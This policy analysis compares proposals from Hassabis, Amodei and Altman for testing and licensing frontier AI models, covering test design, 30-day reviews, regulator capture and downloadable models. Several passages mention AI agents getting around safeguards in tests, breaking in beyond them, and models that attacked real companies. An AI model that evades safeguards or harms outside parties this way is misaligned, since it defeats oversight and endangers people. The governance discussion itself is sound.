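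The tests would change often, perhaps every three months at first, and the body would drop any that had become too easy. It would develop the first tests with the companies. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them without making it safer.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. Hassabis says this "could quickly follow", but he sets no date and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but he said there must be a clear and precise plan for making it mandatory. He also wanted independent audits.

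The June order doesn't provide a legal basis for mandatory tests. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body and oversee it. That authority was meant for the securities business, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before such a body could block an AI model's release.

Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. The idea gained support in September, when Amodei published an essay arguing for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed it. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she would bring the leading companies together to discuss the pace of development. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products,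 so a slowdown would be easier to organise with a government's approval.

### What the Dublin remarks add

Most of what Hassabis said in Dublin about regulation fits this plan. "Certificate" would be a natural name for the result of a mandatory test, and a process that develops "dynamically" sounds like the regular updates. He had also hoped in July that an American body would lead to shared international standards. He had already used the phrase about warning shots in his July interview with Axios, when discussing the risk of cyberattacks that use AI.

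The offline sandbox is the main addition. In July, Hassabis described what the standards body would look for in an agent, but not where it would test the agent. Testing whether an agent will get around a safeguard requires giving it a safeguard to attack, and the recent break-ins happened in tests of that sort. Requiring the first test to be offline would therefore protect outsiders from the standards body's own tests.

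If by "first" Hassabis means before any other use, including internal use, a review in the 30 days before release would come too late. The standards body would need to work with developers much earlier, or at least check their sandboxes during training. Hassabis has not publicly said he wants this, and it would be a larger job than the one he described in July.

### Amodei's regulator and Altman's international body

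In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government itself to be able to block a model or reverse its release. He compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US. Qualified outside testers would examine each model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

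To limit abuse of that power, Amodei would let the government act only on those risks and would add protections against political favouritism. Anthropic had good reason to ask for such protections after what happened to its models in June.

Hassabis would also use benchmark scores to decide which models to test, rather than require developers to submit any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use, so a regulator could get involved early. But a cleverly designed model might become dangerous while staying below the limit. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but only after the model exists, and they give a developer a reason to make its model score just below the threshold. Hassabis thinks companies will want the prestige of the frontier label, which may be true while the tests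 are voluntary. A regulator could reasonably test any model that exceeded either threshold.

Altman has argued for an international body since at least May 2023, when he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post for OpenAI. *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI efforts above a certain level of ability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their use. The post suggested that companies start by voluntarily doing some of what the authority might later require.

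An international body like the IAEA would cover more countries than an American regulator, but only if governments gave it the power. The IAEA can inspect a country's nuclear sites under an agreement with that country and report violations to the UN Security Council, but it can't close a reactor itself. A looser international forum, where governments only compared evidence, would have even less power. Each country would still have to block a dangerous model under its own law.

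| Arrangement | Who tests | Who decides on release | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The developer, unless the Commission steps in | Yes, in the EU |
| Hassabis's body at first | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The developer | No |
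| Hassabis's body later | The same | The body, under federal oversight | Yes, in the US |
| Amodei's regulator | A government agency or authorised private testers | The government | Yes, in the US |
| Altman's 2023 proposal | International inspectors | The international body | Only where governments enforce it |

Amodei's plan would give the US public the firmest protection, because the people who pay for the tests would have no part in the final decision. Hassabis's plan would probably be quicker to start, since its first stage needs only the companies' consent. The US could start with Hassabis's plan and move to Amodei's, provided the voluntary stage doesn't become an excuse for delaying the law.

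InternetUA's account of the Dublin summit also mentions a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for restrictions similar to those Hassabis supported. He reportedly did not sign it, but the description is too brief to identify the letter with confidence, so his missing signature is weak evidence of his views. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviour that no AI system should be allowed. It is fairly close in substance, but it started with about 200 prominent signatories. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the following month asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it was safe. That goes well beyond a standards body, and many more than 400 people signed it.

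### Would the industry control its own examiner?

FINRA's record weakens the case for letting an industry fund its regulator. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on disputes with brokers, found that it labelled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it.

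This problem could be worse for an AI standards body. Thousands of brokers fund FINRA, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each would supply a large share of the budget. A company whose model had just failed a test could threaten to pay less the next year.

Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He argues that the body needs the industry's money to hire excellent engineers and pay for large tests. He is probably right that a normal government agency would struggle to match the companies' salaries. The main federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its director in July, about three months into the job. Kahn says the centre is also believed to have lost influence in disputes over which agency should lead on AI.

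A government agency can also become too dependent on the companies it supervises, so Amodei's model doesn't guarantee independence. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. A compulsory fee that doesn't depend on a company's results would remove the most obvious kind of pressure on whoever runs the tests. Publishing each result would make other kinds easier to spot.

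### Would it favour the largest companies?

Google can afford a department to deal with the standards body, but a young company with one good model may not be able to. A month's delay also costs the smaller company more, because Google has other products to sell while it waits. Large companies would help write the first tests, and their existing models and procedures would influence what counted as good practice. Some critics therefore see the plan as a way for today's leaders to protect their position, and the analyst Carmi Levy called it a "self-serving roadmap".

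The exemption for models below the threshold solves much of this problem. A university group or a startup that builds on another developer's model would have nothing to submit. Hassabis also wants the board to include representatives of open-source developers, who publish models for others to use and change. The problem remains for a small company that reaches the frontier, since its model may be as dangerous as Google's and should get the same test. The fairest solution is to set fees by revenue and lend the company a ready-made offline sandbox, so that it can meet the same rules for less money.

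### Downloadable and foreign models

Hassabis would apply the rules to every frontier model offered in the US, whether its developer is American or foreign and whether the model is kept private or published. Kahn suggests that other countries might come to rely on the test results, as many rely on US decisions about new drugs.

This works less well for models that anyone can download. A developer in another country that publishes a model's weights online and sells nothing in the US has little to lose from an American refusal. The US could forbid websites and cloud companies under its control to offer the model, and large businesses would probably obey. Criminals who had already downloaded it would not, and nobody can recall their copies. The test therefore has to come before publication, when a foreign developer has the least reason to agree to it.

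This is a serious gap. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as nearly equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. A military model is even further out of reach, because a government that builds one for itself does not need the American market.

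Testing in the US is still useful despite the gap, because downloadable models usually come out some months after the best private ones. Testing the private models can therefore show everyone in advance which abilities to expect, and hospitals and software companies could use those months to fix their weaknesses. But only an agreement between governments, especially those of the US and China, could keep a dangerous downloadable model from being published.

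### Are 30 days enough?

The 30-day figure is a political compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft of Trump's order allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allowed 30, and Hassabis chose the same number six weeks later.

In thirty days, a tester with a thousand sandboxes could complete 720,000 automatic one-hour tests. If the agent failed none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 4 in a million, though only for situations like those in the tests. Thirty days is also enough for a standard test of hacking ability, if the test network already exists.

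Testing takes more human time than computer time. Someone has to read the strange results, change the test and run it again, as Anthropic did for weeks before it changed its mind about why its models had attacked real companies. If a tester finds a serious fault on day 25, the developer may need more than the remaining five days to fix it, and the tester then has to examine what is effectively a new model. The standards body should be able to pause the testing period in such a case.

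A much longer wait would also cause problems. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a 90-day review would have lasted longer than the gap between them. Developers might respond by releasing fewer and larger updates, which are harder to test, or by using their best models only internally. A better approach would be to start the review earlier, when a developer's staff first get the model, and keep the last 30 days for checking the final version. Under the present wording, a developer could also hand the model over a few days before launch, so the body needs a minimum period more than a longer maximum.

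### Did the standards body exist by December 2026?

Hassabis wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of the year. The idea quickly won support from people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

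Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story from 20 July, reports that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to Kahn, and the SEC would oversee the new body. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator.

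OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Digital Journal's article of the same title (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis. On 28 September, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now intended to set up the body themselves, under the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

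There is no public evidence that the Standards Authority was testing models by early December. It may have made progress in private, but with less than four weeks left, Hassabis was likely to miss his target.

A body without federal oversight would also lack FINRA's main source of power, which is compulsory membership. US law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a broker it expels can't simply carry on trading. An AI company that disliked a result could leave the Standards Authority and release its model anyway, unless it had signed a contract not to. The companies could give the body some power by agreeing in advance to publish every result and to hold back any model that failed. Governments and large customers could strengthen it further by refusing to buy models that hadn't passed.
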